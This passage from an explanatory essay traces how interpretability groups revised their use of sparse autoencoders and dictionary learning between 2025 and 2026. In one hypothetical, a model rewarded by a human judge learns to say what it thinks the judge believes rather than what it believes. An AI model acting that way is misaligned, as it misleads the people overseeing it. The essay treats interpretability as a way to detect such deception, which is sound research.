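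Intentional design also requires a more accurate description of the model. According to Goodfire, researchers would use the meanings of a model's parts to predict what it will learn from a piece of training data, and intervene if they don't want it to learn that. Rough labels are good enough for someone looking for ideas, but here a mistake could lead a developer to train the model badly, which gives Goodfire a reason to keep working on accuracy. Its researchers no longer expect single-direction features to provide that accuracy, and now look to curved groups of features and to parameter decomposition.

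### Academic groups

Surveys give the best view of what academics say their work is for. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, March 2025) introduced mechanistic interpretability as a way to understand the inner workings of language models. In November 2026, Barez and colleagues asked whether such understanding makes models safer. They were unsure whether current methods are suited to the serious failures that behavioural tests miss.

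The surveys differ partly because the first covers one method, while the second covers the whole field and has safety in its title. The difference therefore isn't evidence that anyone changed their mind, although Ziyu Yao of George Mason University worked on both. It does show that by late 2026 academics were treating the safety value of interpretability as something they needed to demonstrate.

Barez and colleagues also list complete understanding as one of six research orientations, under the name "ambitious interpretability". Another is pragmatic interpretability, the approach of Google DeepMind's team. The other four are studying how models learn, tracing the causes of behaviour over time, asking models to interpret themselves, and automating the research. The survey lists opportunity cost among the risks of mechanistic interpretability, because the same resources could have gone to other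 safety work. The complete set of features, which Olah described in 2023 as a guiding goal for his team, had become one of several options to be weighed against other uses of those resources.

Many SAE designers still want accurate features, as the work on feature absorption and SynthSAEBench shows, but they rarely need a complete list of them.

### How complete does a dictionary need to be?

By the end of March 2025, researchers on both sides of the argument about SAEs had stopped expecting them to produce a complete and true list. In the exchange Marks copied, Neel Nanda divided the original hopes into three: finding problems nobody had anticipated, representing them as clear concepts, and breaking a model down completely. He thought only the first remained promising.

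Marks had never considered completeness very important. He doubted that exhaustive, highly accurate interpretability would be much more useful than a vague, approximate kind. He argued that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, a poor version should be useful already. He was content to treat SAEs as a fancy form of clustering (sorting similar data into groups) with a loose connection to the model's mechanisms. But he accepted that many people had hoped for enumerative safety and had good reason to be disappointed.

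Another participant, apparently a colleague of Nanda's, also compared SAEs to clustering. Such methods give a quick first impression of what a model is doing, but leave things out and often draw boundaries in the wrong places. Once researchers have a hypothesis, a method trained on labelled examples will probably work better. This participant liked the CLT papers, partly because the papers acknowledge that researchers may have to correct a dictionary by hand.

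Marks disagreed with Nanda about where interpretability is most valuable. He guessed that only about 35% of its expected value would come from discovering problems nobody had anticipated. He expected most of the value to come from overseeing a model's thinking when researchers have no data that isolates the part they care about.

Suppose developers reward a model for answers that a human judge considers correct. The model could learn to say what it believes or what it thinks the judge believes. When the two beliefs agree, both habits produce the same answer, so those examples cannot show which habit the model has learned or help train a probe to distinguish them. If the model had a readable feature for the judge's opinion, a researcher could suppress it and see whether the answers changed.

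Marks had tried something similar on a classifier that identified people's professions from their biographies and had learned to rely on gender. He and his colleagues removed the features that looked related to gender, without any labelled data that separated gender from profession. Deleting gendered words from the text later turned out to work well too. Marks accepted that the task had been easier than he thought, but not that this undermined the general argument. Another commenter doubted that the problem would arise much in practice, because a developer could put as much effort into creating better data as into interpretability.

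*Scalable End to End Interpretability* gives sparse features a different justification. It proposes training an AI assistant to answer people's questions about a model, using information that has to pass through a narrow channel. A short list of features suits this channel because people can inspect the list. The features no longer need to undo superposition, and the paper suggests that logical formulas might work better than lists.

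### Why did they continue?

Different goals partly explain why some groups kept investing in dictionary learning. These groups were largely using dictionaries for jobs that Google DeepMind's experiments had not tested. Anthropic wanted to trace computations and Goodfire wanted to find unfamiliar concepts in models of biology, and a probe for harmful intent can't measure success at either.

The two sides had fairly similar goals. Smith and colleagues also wrote that an imperfect understanding could be enough to debug a model or detect deception, and they were not sure that a model has "true concepts" to find. Like Marks, they thought a promising method should already be useful. The two sides could still reach opposite decisions because they interpreted the results differently.

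Nanda counted the success of linear probes as evidence against SAEs. Marks considered a probe outside interpretability if researchers use it only as a classifier and never examine the direction it finds. On this view, when such a probe outperforms SAEs, it shows that interpretability as a whole is less necessary than people had thought. It gives researchers who still want to do interpretability little reason to switch from SAEs to another method.

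A reader of Smith and colleagues' notes objected that the experiment began with a human definition of harmful intent. The model's own concept might differ slightly, so an SAE that captured it perfectly could lose to a probe fitted to the human labels. The reader suggested predicting the model's behaviour instead, such as whether it would refuse a request after reading part of it.

Olah had made a related argument about vision models two years earlier. A probe can detect dog heads in a layer that represents only snouts, fur and eyes, because these parts together predict a dog's head very well. This would mislead a researcher studying what the layer represents, but it wouldn't matter to someone who only wants to find pictures of dogs. The objection therefore supports using SAEs to study models, but not to detect harmful requests.

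Other results divided researchers in the same way. On the day Anthropic released its CLT papers, Arthur Conmy of Google DeepMind called the work exciting but thought SAEs were still underperforming given how much the field had invested in them. Heap and colleagues found that SAEs score about as well on randomised models as on trained ones, which looks like a serious problem for the method. In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, agarriga instead blames the automatic labelling of features and expects the labelling to improve as AI systems write more specific descriptions.

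Anthropic kept investing in dictionary learning even though it knew of the problems. The feed for its Transformer Circuits Thread lists notes on "five hurdles" and on feature sensitivity for July 2024. For October 2024, it lists a comparison of harmfulness classifiers built on features with classifiers built on raw activations, five months before Google DeepMind published a similar comparison.

Access to large models is a weaker explanation. If it were the deciding factor, companies with their own advanced models would have continued and outsiders would have stopped. Google DeepMind had such models and cut back, while academics continued on small open ones. Goodfire had no large language model of its own, but in February 2026 it described collecting activations from a trillion-parameter model. Access did affect what each group could study. According to Templeton and colleagues, Anthropic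 kept Claude 3 Sonnet private for safety and competitive reasons and did not publish its size, so outsiders could not have repeated their work on the same model.

Sunk investment does not seem to explain why groups continued with dictionary learning, because those that had spent the most were not the slowest to change. Google DeepMind's team had invested heavily in SAEs, yet it was the first of the large teams to announce a retreat. Anthropic was developing crosscoders within months of its largest SAE result, and Goodfire withdrew a product it had built on SAEs. The free dictionaries produced by past spending help explain why people still use SAEs, but not why they design new ones.

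Commercial fit applies mainly to Goodfire, which needs customers and investors to believe in interpretability. That need would lead the company to stay in the field but replace any method that did not sell or work well enough. Goodfire's history matches this, although the company has not said why it withdrew its SAE service. Not being tied to one technique also suits a business, because it can change its product without giving up its purpose. Commercial fit does not explain why universities continued, and it explains little about Anthropic's research, which mostly serves the company's own investigations of Claude.

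The record therefore best supports the explanation that the groups both used dictionary learning for different purposes and interpreted the same evidence differently. There are too few groups to tell how much each factor contributed. The table compares each group's positions in early 2025 and late 2026.

| Group | Tool | Intermediate aim | Final aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Revised: uses CLTs to trace circuits and newer methods for much of its other work, but still uses SAEs | Revised: puts explaining and detecting particular behaviours ahead of a complete list of features | Kept: safer AI |
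| Goodfire | Revised: groups of directions, parameter decomposition and probes in place of its SAE product | Revised: still wants an accurate breakdown of a model, but not into features with single directions | Kept: control over models through their internal parts, now including training |
| Academic groups | Kept: mostly SAEs, in new designs | Unclear: many want accurate features, but few ask for a complete list | Unclear: some want understanding for its own sake and others want safety |
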